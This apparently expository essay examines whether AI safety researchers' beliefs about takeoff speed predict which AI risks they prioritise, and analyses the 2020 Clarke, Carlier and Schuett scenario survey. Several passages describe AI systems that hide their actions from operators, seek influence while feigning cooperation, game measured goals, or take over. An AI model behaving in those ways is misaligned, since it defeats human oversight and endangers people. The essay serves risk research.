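# Do AI researchers' beliefs about takeoff speed predict which AI risks they prioritise? The survey evidence

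## Takeoff speed, risk scenarios and why beliefs about them might go together

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) moves from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond that of any person or institution. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing large-scale harm, have argued about it for more than a decade. Some expect the change to take days or months, others years or decades. They also disagree about which dangers deserve the most attention. Some worry most about an AI system that escapes human control. Others worry more about criminals and dictators with powerful AI, war between states, or a gradual loss of human influence that nobody chose.

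A common explanation is that people who expect a fast takeoff fear a single misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended), because the first system to take off will have no equal. On the same account, people who expect a slow takeoff foresee many AI systems with many owners, so they worry more about what the owners will do to each other and to everyone else. This explanation may be right, and a survey could check whether people's beliefs do go together in this way. Surveys since 2012 have touched on both subjects, but none of the published write-ups seems to compare the two answers respondent by respondent.

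### What the words mean

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has today's usual information sources and technological aids. It ends when the machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A takeoff is fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Usage has since loosened. "Fast" now commonly covers anything from days to months, while "slow" covers anything from years upward.

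Beliefs about takeoff speed are separate from timelines, which are beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive. A survey question about arrival dates alone therefore doesn't measure beliefs about takeoff. Bostrom points out that someone could expect a very long wait for human-level machines and still expect a fast takeoff once they arrive. An online essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, defends the opposite pairing, arguing that a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts soon than if it starts late. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

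The outcome of a takeoff depends on whether anyone gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The outcome is unipolar if one actor holds that kind of power and multipolar if several actors of comparable power remain.

Risk scenarios are the routes by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In a *misaligned takeover*, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humans. For example, a largely automated army might ignore its commanders' orders. In *misuse*, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group gets a model to design a pathogen. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) stresses that misuse does not require any fault in the machine, since an AI that faithfully serves its user is dangerous when the user wants mass death. AI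 could also lead to *war*. If a nuclear power came to believe that a rival's AI would soon make its missiles useless, it might strike while they still worked.

*Structural risk* is harder to picture because it involves no malicious actor or malfunctioning system. In one scenario, companies hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, until, after some years, people can no longer run the economy without AI or change the economy's direction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list unsafe development races, economic displacement and "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that make AI hazardous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related route, in which many smaller AI-induced disruptions weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible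 collapse.

These families overlap. Survey designers have to decide whether a war over AI counts as misuse, a structural failure or a category of its own.

### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

The classic argument for a link starts with the gaps between competitors. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with multiple warheads, and estimated that the leading power was ahead of its nearest rival by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If AI projects are spaced like that, the leader would complete a week-long takeoff before the runner-up started, but in a thirty-year takeoff even projects five years apart would be going through it at the same time. For a takeoff of moderate length, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

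A project that finishes its takeoff while everyone else is still near the human level plausibly has a decisive strategic advantage. It might not use that advantage, just as the United States did not try to rule the world during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. But if it does, it can disable its competitors, and its AI's goals then determine what happens. If those goals are not the ones the AI's makers intended, nobody is left with the power to correct the mistake.

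That last "if" carries a good deal of weight. Speed alone gives a single winner, and Bostrom is explicit that the single power at the top could be a democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI. To get from there to misaligned takeover one also has to think that the winning system will probably not obey its owners. Fast takeoff lends this some support, because it leaves so little time to notice a fault: in Bostrom's account humanity's fate then rests almost wholly on preparations already in place. Someone who trusts those preparations, though, should worry about the owners instead, and later writers have argued that a fast takeoff makes human power grabs more dangerous as well. (*The free world must prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* essay series, has a version of this worry, with authoritarian states that use superintelligence for conquest.)

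A slow takeoff, by contrast, should shift concern towards misuse and war. News of the technology spreads, rivals catch up, governments step in, and many people come to hold powerful AI at once, so their quarrels and crimes start to matter. This half of the argument is weaker, because while a terrorist group or rival state has years to acquire powerful AI, governments have the same years to train experts, try out safeguards and negotiate treaties, which Bostrom lists as benefits of a slow takeoff. Which effect is bigger determines whether misuse and war become more likely in absolute terms, or only more prominent because a sudden takeover is less likely. Bostrom sees particular problems with a moderate takeoff, where upheaval comes too fast for new institutions and may give small groups a chance at disproportionate influence.

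### A six-month lead

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them *L* months ahead, and capability doubles every *D* months. The leader's capability is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's, so the same lead in months gives a larger advantage when takeoff is faster.

If the doubling time is two months, a six-month lead puts the leader three doublings, or 8 times, ahead. If the doubling time is two years, the same lead is only a quarter of a doubling, which puts the leader about 1.2 times ahead. The leader would need a six-year lead to be 8 times ahead at this slower pace.

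The 8 should not be taken too literally, partly because being 8 times as capable as the nearest rival is far from being stronger than everyone combined. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold rise in productivity, and that even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. At a doubling every two months, a 1,000-fold gain takes about 20 months. A project that starts with a larger share of the world's resources needs a smaller gain. Another participant objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the right armies or steal what others made. Christiano doubted the part about theft. He thought a firm that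 grew rich on AI was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with robbing everyone else.

History makes it harder to say how large a lead is decisive. The same reading group argued over the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Sceptics pointed to disease and to the Spaniards' many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, answered that an AI could find local allies too, and might emerge dominant from a war that looked from the outside like one between human factions. In a longer essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he used historical cases to argue that even a gradual takeoff could end with one dominant power. If that is right, a person can consistently expect both a slow takeoff and a single winner.

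The formula also treats the lead as fixed, but in practice followers shorten *L* by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff and stealing its files. Bostrom grants this, and notes that in many of the historical races the laggard had help from espionage and published work, so the gaps of 1 to 60 months already include the effect of that help. But he also compares the race to cycling, where a rider who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. Similarly, a follower that is years behind may no longer be able to use what it steals.

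Copying could speed up along with everything else, in which case a faster takeoff would not increase the leader's advantage. Going from a doubling every two years to one every two months is a twelvefold acceleration. If hiring, spying and imitation also become twelve times faster, a gap that would have been six months shrinks to two weeks, and the leader is still ahead by a factor of 2^(0.5/2), or about 1.2. A fast takeoff favours the leader only to the extent that AI research speeds up more than the spread of its results does. That seems likely, since AI can write code at any hour while a rival still has to recruit people and build data centres, but it is an additional assumption, and people can reasonably disagree about how large the difference would be.

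Uneven acceleration inside the takeoff pushes in the leader's favour. Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Past it there may be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research makes further progress much faster. Bostrom's own example has a six-month lead as well. Let a takeoff last twelve months, nine of them up to the crossover and three from there to strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is in its sixth month, still three months short of the crossover. Both projects were in takeoff at the same time and one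 of them won outright.

So a faster takeoff tends to produce a single winner, but whether it does depends on several factors. Even so, the two sides agree about this link more than their debate suggests. Christiano, who became the best-known defender of slow takeoff, accepted in the 2014 discussion that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. But he doubted that the changes would be so fast.

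### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano set out those doubts in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quotes much of it in a transcript where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of fast takeoff, answers it passage by passage. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. Whoever builds the better system would therefore have rivals nearly as strong, in a world that had already changed a great deal, so no single laboratory would suddenly gain control of the future.

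Yudkowsky rejects the inference that slightly worse technology will have only slightly smaller effects. He points to chimpanzees, which have most of what makes a human brain but have achieved far less than a tenth of what humans have. He also argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will keep quiet, while one able to hide everything will strike, so a small gain in skill produces an abrupt change in behaviour. And regulation may keep weaker systems from doing much in the economy before the stronger one arrives. Christiano had argued in his essay that evolution did not optimise chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be working on usefulness all along. Yudkowsky does not accept that this difference implies smooth progress. Neither man is certain of every part of his view. Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, according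 to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The essay also changed what "slow" means. Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate. This is slow only compared with a faster takeoff, and the whole transition might take a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. This complicates the claimed link, because Bostrom's argument gives no firm prediction about how many winners a moderate takeoff would produce.

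The word "slow" has confused even people in the field. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, an online post, describes how its writer had long taken "slow" to mean more calendar time, though people who used it often meant a smooth takeoff, which may well take less time. A slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates how quickly AI's capabilities improve from how quickly its impact on the world grows. A researcher could easily expect capabilities to improve quickly and impact to grow slowly, so their answer to a question about "takeoff speed" is close to useless if the question doesn't specify which of the two it refers to.

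Christiano's other essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), does more to undermine the simple version of the link. It opens by rejecting the stock image of a powerful AI that surprises its creators and quickly overwhelms humanity. Christiano instead assumes that AI is already in wide use, which fits a slower takeoff, and describes two ways things could go wrong.

In one scenario, AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure. Companies pursue profit and end up manipulating their customers. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding failures, so reported safety rises while real safety does not. People notice that something is wrong, but they are getting richer, there is no single moment of disaster, and any country that stops to fix the problem falls behind. Humans gradually lose control over the years. In the other scenario, training happens to produce systems that seek influence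 for its own sake. They behave well while doing so is useful to them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which humans cannot recover, and the systems stop cooperating.

Both are misalignment stories. Christiano writes that fast takeoff is a risk factor "but I'm scared even if we have several years". If takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stock image of AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory. Speed therefore mostly changes the form of misalignment he expects, and does not shift his concern to misuse or war.

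A survey could easily miss this. Christiano's story about measurement involves competition, bad incentives and no obvious culprit, so many people would call it a structural risk, but he classes it as a failure of alignment. A survey could therefore count two respondents with the same expectations under different risks, depending on how the questionnaire defines its categories.

### Likely, worrying, worth working on

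Even with clearly defined risk categories, "which AI risks do you prioritise?" can mean several things. A respondent may think a scenario is likely, find it the most worrying, or want the next grant to go to it, but often not all three.

Researchers can measure likelihood by asking for the plain probability of a scenario or for a conditional probability, which is the chance that this scenario was the cause, given that AI has caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). The two measures can respond differently to takeoff speed. For example, someone might think that in a fast takeoff misaligned takeover has a 16% chance and all other AI catastrophes together have 4%. They might also think that in a slow takeoff developers would catch most of the faults, so misaligned takeover would drop to 4% while the rest stayed at 4%. The conditional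 share of the other catastrophes would then rise from a fifth to a half, even though this person considers misuse or war no more likely than before. Conditional answers could therefore show the expected link even if slow takeoff only made alignment easier.

Concern about a risk depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Kasirzadeh notes that risk, as a quantity, usually combines likelihood with impact. A person might think an AI-assisted terrorist attack much more probable than an AI takeover and still worry more about the takeover, because they believe civilisation would recover from the attack but not from the takeover.

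A risk's priority depends on both how likely it is and how far people can reduce it. Suppose a researcher gives war over AI a 10% chance and misaligned takeover a 5% chance. She thinks a new research programme could cut the chance of takeover by a tenth, but the chance of war by only a hundredth, because diplomats listen to generals rather than to researchers like her. The programme would then lower the chance of takeover by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of war by 0.1, so she should work on takeover even though she considers it half as likely. Given these estimates, the result is the same whether she expects the takeoff to last a month or ten years.

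People can prioritise a risk scenario for reasons other than its probability. Bostrom advises activists who want the greatest expected effect to plan mostly for scenarios in which governments stay out of the picture, *even if* they think governments will more probably take charge, because private individuals can do more when governments are absent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It sets mistakes aside partly because severe harm from them seems less likely. It gives structural risks less direct attention because the category is very large and each risk in it often needs its own approach. Their lower priority is therefore not evidence that they were judged less likely.

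Work to reduce one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, because they produce systems that do what their users want. Someone who thinks misalignment is the most likely catastrophe might therefore prefer to fund governance, or methods of controlling AI that do not give more power to whoever instructs it.

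So a researcher's views may not fit the common explanation. She could expect a ten-year takeoff and still put misalignment first because she agrees with Christiano about influence-seeking systems, because she thinks only a takeover would be permanent, or because it is the only problem she is trained to work on. Another researcher could expect a takeoff to last a few weeks, conclude that no alignment research will be ready in time, and spend his career working on treaties to prevent a takeoff.

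### What a direct test needs

Finding out how common such people are requires a cross-tabulation, which compares each respondent's answer to a takeoff question with the same person's answer to a question about scenarios or priorities. Totals for each question are not enough. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 50 expect a fast takeoff and 50 a slow one, and 50 put misalignment first. The link would be strong if 40 of the 50 who put misalignment first expected a fast takeoff, and absent if 25 did, but the published totals would be the same in both cases. Two separate surveys of similar people cannot show the link either, however good each one is.

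The takeoff question should specify a starting point, an end point and a length of time, so that respondents don't read "slow" as "smooth", and it should be separate from any question about when human-level AI will arrive. The question about risks should specify whether respondents are to give a probability, a conditional probability, a level of concern or a view on where more money should go. If the survey also asks for timelines and employer, analysts can check whether beliefs about takeoff speed still predict which risks people prioritise among those with similar timelines at similar organisations. Employer matters because colleagues tend to pick up each other's opinions, so staff at a laboratory who expect a fast takeoff and fear misalignment may have acquired both views from the same few people.

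## August 2020: 75 safety and governance researchers weigh five scenarios

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or on AI governance, the study of how laws, companies and institutions should handle AI. They wanted to know which routes to an AI catastrophe these people thought most likely. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

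Clarke and colleagues collected detailed answers about risk from the people whose priorities the common explanation is meant to account for, but their summary reports no separate question about takeoff speed. The survey can still put some limits on how neatly beliefs about takeoff speed could predict those priorities.

### Who answered, and what they read

The authors invited some independent researchers and the staff of about a dozen organisations. Several do mainly technical work, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Mila in Montreal. Others mainly study policy or long-term risks, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life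 Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The list also included AI Impacts, the Partnership on AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, but not OpenAI or DeepMind.

Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that this survey, unlike earlier ones of AI experts in general, went to people who already worked on AI risks professionally. That suits the question here, which is about the safety field. But the sample may include few of the most committed believers in fast takeoff. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, only one worked at MIRI, where Yudkowsky works. The other 32 didn't name one, so some of them could also have worked there.

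Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the conditional probability that each of five scenarios was responsible. The authors chose the five scenarios that had featured most in earlier discussions and added an "other scenarios" option. Two of the five come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

| Scenario | The description, shortened | Mentions speed? | AI systems involved |
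|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of value | Yes | One |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces AIs that seek influence; once capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence for good | No | Several |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | No | Several |
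| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe | No | Unspecified |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe | No | Unspecified |

The scenarios were defined to limit overlap. The easy-to-measure-goals scenario counted only if neither of the other two misalignment scenarios also happened, and misuse excluded anything done in a war that would not have broken out without AI. The authors also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Respondents rated their confidence from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6, meaning as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die.

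The authors had no experience with large surveys and first tested the questionnaire on about ten people, who filled it in on a call while thinking aloud. According to Clarke's follow-up essay, *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), one tester would ask for a change and the next would ask to undo it, because they disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive.

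### Similar averages, very different people

As a group, the respondents did not favour any one of the named scenarios. The median for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because some respondents gave very high estimates. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

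The medians add up to only 70% to 82.5%, which is possible because medians of separate questions don't have to sum to 100%. The means are harder to explain, since they add up to slightly more than 100% even if most of the named scenarios are at the bottom of their range. The one-hour rule is a likely reason. If people who had barely thought about war left that question blank, the mean for war comes only from those who had taken an interest in it, and each scenario's mean comes from a slightly different group.

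Clarke and colleagues present disagreement as their key result, but some of their evidence for it is weaker than the rest. They report that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. However, six options that share 100% average only about 17% each, so low answers are bound to be common. If all 75 people had agreed exactly, each giving, say, 10% to four options and 30% to the other two, all three figures would have been 100%.

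For "Superintelligence", the lower quartile of answers was 5% and the upper quartile 20%, a gap of 15 percentage points. For other options the gap was as much as 31 points. Answers for "Superintelligence" were on average 13 points from the mean, and this average distance ranged from 9 to 18 points across all six options. For comparison, the authors imagine a field split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. For any given option, one person in six would then be 83 points above the mean and everyone else 17 points below it, for an average distance of about 28 points. The average distances in the survey were roughly a third to two-thirds of that.

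The respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence rating of 2 out of 6, so part of the spread is probably guesswork, which makes any underlying pattern harder to find.

The scenario probabilities are conditional on an AI catastrophe, so they also don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Alexander, who had read a fuller paper on the survey, reports that the median respondent put the chance at about 10%, or about 5% within the next 50 years, rising to about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. Suppose two people both give war a conditional probability of 20%, but one thinks an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and the other thinks 50%. The first then assigns a 0.2% chance to a catastrophic war over AI and the second 10%, a fiftyfold difference.

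### Takeoff speed inside the "Superintelligence" answer

"Superintelligence" is the only one of the five scenarios whose description includes speed. It requires a single system with hostile goals to rise quickly and gain complete domination. Respondents' answers about this scenario therefore partly reflect their beliefs about takeoff speed, but there is no way to tell how much.

For example, suppose an AI catastrophe has occurred. One respondent thinks there is a 90% chance that takeoff was fast and, if it was, a 20% chance that a single hostile system was to blame. Another puts these probabilities at 30% and 60%. Both would answer 18%, which is at the top of the range of the survey's mean answers. Their answers would be the same even though their probabilities of a fast takeoff differ by a factor of three.

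A takeoff question would have revealed this difference, but the answers would have needed careful interpretation. Someone who rules out fast takeoff has to give "Superintelligence" 0%, which raises their conditional probabilities for the other options, including war and misuse. It would be fairer to exclude "Superintelligence" and compare how people who expect fast and slow takeoffs divide the remaining probability between Christiano's two scenarios on one side and war and misuse on the other.

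The label was also a problem. Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, and the authors later decided that naming this one after the whole book was probably a mistake, even though it is the one most people remember. "Hostile" is also an awkward word for Bostrom's argument, in which an AI can be dangerous because it is indifferent to people. A respondent who expected an indifferent AI to take over within a week might have been unsure which scenario covered that.

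Even so, the answers are evidence against the simplest version of the common explanation, that researchers who worry about misalignment are worried about one system that takes off fast. The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three misalignment scenarios. (This is higher than the sum of the three medians because each person's answers were added up before the median was taken.) All three scenarios had means of 15% to 18%, so "Superintelligence" accounts for only about a third of the average concern about misalignment. The other two-thirds went to scenarios with several AI systems and no stated speed. Some respondents may have pictured those scenarios happening fast, but they still involve more than one system.

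### Why 69% had lowered their estimate

Sixty-nine percent of respondents, or about 52 people if all 75 answered, said they gave the "Superintelligence" scenario a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field.

Clarke and colleagues warn against reading this as declining belief in fast takeoff, even though speed is part of the scenario. They write that people might now think some other catastrophe will probably happen first, without finding fast takeoff or the scenario's other premises any less plausible than before.

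A researcher could lower her probability for "Superintelligence" without changing her mind about takeoff. In 2014 a new researcher might have given 60% to "Superintelligence", then the only scenario described in detail, and 40% to everything else. By 2020 she has read about influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals and gives those 30% between them. If she takes the 30% from her older categories in proportion, "Superintelligence" falls to 42%. According to the survey report, almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in roughly the previous four years, so anyone who joined the field before about 2016 had seen new scenarios added in a similar way.

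A change of mind about takeoff would lower the estimate as well, and so would more optimism about the goals AI systems will have. These explanations are hard to separate because Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff and his two failure stories came out only a year apart, so many readers would have encountered both at around the same time. The summary doesn't report how many of the 52 had lowered their probability of a fast takeoff, or how many had also lowered their estimate for misuse, though either figure would help.

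Respondents may also have misremembered their earlier views. Someone who started in 2012 had to recall an opinion from eight years earlier, which they may never have put into a number. And the survey reached only people who were still in the field, so it missed those who had lost interest in "Superintelligence" and changed careers, and those who had left because they thought the problem was hopeless.

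The 69% figure is good evidence that researchers in the field had stopped focusing their worries on one scenario. It is weak evidence that beliefs about takeoff caused this change, because a longer list of possible catastrophes would have produced much the same figure.

### Weak correlations between scenarios

If takeoff beliefs divided researchers into camps, those who gave war a high probability would tend to give misuse a high one too and "Superintelligence" a low one, because war and misuse are both supposed to worry people who expect a slow takeoff.

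Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked in the comments whether there were any strong correlations of this kind. Clarke replied with the coefficients for pairs of scenarios, ranked from highest to lowest, and concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". (A coefficient of 1 would mean that two answers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.)

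This counts against the idea of two neat camps. It leaves room for a moderate link, though, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that takeoff beliefs are the only thing connecting people's answers about war with their answers about misuse, and that they have the same correlation, *r*, with each. Then

correlation between war and misuse = *r* × *r*

If takeoff beliefs correlate with each fear at *r* = 0.8, they largely determine both answers, and fear of war and fear of misuse correlate at 0.64. Clarke probably would not have called that weak. If *r* is 0.4, the two fears correlate at only 0.16. The weak correlations that Clarke found could therefore be consistent with an *r* of 0.4, which would be a link worth knowing about.

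Other features of the survey would also have hidden a pattern. Because the shares add up to a fixed total, raising one lowers others, which pushes correlations between them downwards whatever people believe. Respondents' low confidence adds noise. Clarke also told Bensinger that the correlations could have been stronger without the one-hour rule. The rule probably removed more low answers than high ones. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* notes that people who have thought about a scenario at length are likely to take it more seriously. A researcher who finds an AI-driven war far-fetched has little reason to spend an hour on it, so the comparison lacks her low number for war, and detecting a correlation requires low numbers as well as high ones.

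### Policy people and technical people

Clarke and colleagues left a breakdown by occupation out of their summary. They had prepared a write-up of the full results and offered it to anyone who explained why they wanted it. They also shared it privately with researchers at FHI and elsewhere but did not release it widely, reportedly because of worries about bad publicity.

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten is therefore the best public account of the fuller paper. He reports that respondents were slightly more concerned about the dangers closest to their own work. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while people in technical jobs worried more about a failure to solve hard optimisation problems, meaning misalignment. Alexander found the graphs hard to read and estimated the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%.

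A 50% gap is large in relative terms, but it is small compared with the disagreement among individuals, whose answers were on average 9 to 18 points from the mean. Most of that disagreement must therefore have been between people who did similar work. Still, occupation is a serious alternative to takeoff speed as an explanation of what people fear, and it could make takeoff speed look more important than it is.

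Suppose that technical researchers give war 10% and policy researchers give it 15%, and that takeoff beliefs make no difference within either group. Suppose also that 80% of those who expect a fast takeoff do technical work, against 40% of those who expect a slow one. The average answer for war is then 11% among those who expect a fast takeoff and 13% among those who expect a slow one. A survey that compared only takeoff beliefs and answers about war would show the predicted link, even though it was entirely due to people's jobs.

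Comparing people within the same occupation would expose this, but it could also remove a real effect. Some researchers may have chosen technical work because they expected a fast takeoff and concluded that a solution had to be ready in advance. Their beliefs about takeoff would then have shaped their priorities partly through their choice of job. Work can also influence belief. A person who reads about arms control all day will imagine more ways for a war to start, and is more likely to have passed the one-hour mark on war. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know what people believed before they took their jobs.

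Alexander was surprised instead that war and misuse had no clear lead over "Superintelligence". He had expected them to come out well ahead because people might destroy themselves with the help of AI before the more futuristic dangers arrived. A slow takeoff would strengthen that argument by leaving more time for a war to come first. If most respondents had expected a slow takeoff and reasoned as Alexander did, war and misuse should have had a clear lead. At least one of those conditions therefore did not hold, but the survey does not show which.

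### Which catastrophes counted

Some readers objected to how the survey defined the catastrophe that respondents had to assume. The definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included cases where humans survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one reader noticed that the survey's question seemed to include catastrophes caused by a *lack* of AI. For example, if nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war breaks out that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented, a different approach to AI would have avoided the catastrophe. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Another reader thought it was a bad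 idea to cover both too much AI and too little in one question, because they could call for opposite remedies, such as shutting down AI research and funding more of it. The authors defended the combination because humanity could have avoided either kind of catastrophe by making different decisions about AI.

They guessed that most participants had not thought of the issue and that it had not distorted the results much. But Daniel Filan, who took part, remembered being unsure whether to include those catastrophes, and they conceded that this suggested the ambiguity had some effect.

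A nuclear war that AGI could have stopped would probably have shown up in "other scenarios", because the description of "War" requires developments in AI to have helped cause the war. So some of the 20% median for "other" may reflect how broadly respondents read the definition. Those who read it broadly and expected AGI to take a long time would have had particular reason to put a high probability on "other", which would make it partly a measure of timelines. It is impossible to say how much, although some respondents described their scenarios in the comment box, and most of those scenarios had never been written up in public.

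Overlap between the named scenarios is a bigger problem for the link with takeoff speed. For example, two countries at war might rush to deploy military AI, and one country's systems might seek influence for themselves and seize control. This doesn't fit the "War" option well, because that option requires deliberate human action as the immediate cause. But the catastrophe would not have happened without the war, so a respondent thinking about how to prevent it might well choose "War". Several respondents said that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke agrees in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*. He suspects that even people who accepted the categories understood them differently. He says such misunderstandings can be "silent", because no one can tell from the data that two people answered different questions.

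Misunderstandings that respondents didn't report could make researchers look more divided than they are. The authors' finding that there is no consensus is therefore less secure than the spread of estimates suggests, and they advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

The survey had no preregistered hypotheses, so its authors had not committed in advance to what they would test and how. Clarke calls this a reason for somewhat more scepticism, and admits mostly hoping that interesting findings would emerge from the data. Early readers found the first set of conclusions flawed, and the authors had to start again. The lack of preregistration matters little for simple results such as the medians, but more for findings picked out afterwards, which may include the differences by occupation.

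### From likelihood to priorities

The survey asked what would probably have gone wrong, and its authors said it was not meant to find out what people would do about it. One reader, Maxime Riché, still used the results to estimate priorities, by matching each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely. Riché calculated that partial solutions to alignment would be as important as solving the hard version of the problem, and that improving cooperation would be about half as important.

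Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields of work don't correspond to scenarios one to one. Better cooperation, for instance, might reduce the risk of misaligned AI as well as the risk of war. He thought it more useful to compare specific plans. Riché replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across several fields, that misalignment seemed to overlap little with war and misuse, and that rough comparisons took little effort. He wondered whether the survey showed technical alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse to be within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

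By the medians, they are well within it, since the highest is only twice the lowest. But Riché's calculation applies to a field that pools its opinions, while the explanation about takeoff speed concerns individuals. A respondent who gives 70% to influence-seeking AI and 5% to war thinks the first is fourteen times as likely as the second, and has strong views about where to work even if the averages are equal. Clarke's objection about fields also applies to individuals. This respondent might still work on cooperation between states if she thought a race between them was the main reason anyone would deploy influence-seeking AI.

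One question came closer to people's reasons by asking which arguments had motivated respondents to work on AI safety or governance. It offered two categories, "general" and "specific" arguments. Some respondents rejected the distinction and others misunderstood it, so the authors could not draw clear conclusions and dropped the subject. Clarke came to believe that people's motives are too idiosyncratic to fit into categories that make sense to everyone, and that the survey should have had more open questions. He also thought the team should have seriously considered interviews, where a researcher can ask what someone means and how one belief leads to another.

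Outside researchers cannot search the answers for patterns the three authors missed, because the authors promised participants that nobody else would see the raw data. The authors found this promise frustrating when they later wanted more people to help with the analysis.

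## 2021 to 2022: takeoff speed is treated as a question of its own

The August 2020 survey included a fast takeoff in its "Superintelligence" scenario, so a low estimate for that scenario could have reflected doubts about the speed or about any other part of it. In 2021 Sam Clarke, who co-wrote that survey, and Sammy Martin compared seven published accounts of how AI could take control from humans, and recorded the speed of each one separately from its other features. A year later a questionnaire asked experts to rate takeoff speed and type of risk separately.

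### Seven takeover stories

Clarke and Martin counted a story as fast if AI capabilities jump suddenly, well beyond what past progress would suggest. They also noted whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what is wrong with the systems' goals. In a failure of outer alignment, developers train a system on a target that isn't what people want, such as fewer *reported* crimes. In a failure of inner alignment, a system picks up an unrelated goal during training, such as staying switched on.

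Sorted by speed and by number of systems, the seven stories look like this:

| | One AI system takes over | Many AI systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | "Brain in a box" | "Flash economy" |
| **No sudden jump** | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff that ends in a decisive strategic advantage | Christiano's two failure stories from 2019, his later "Another (outer) alignment failure story", and "Production Web" |

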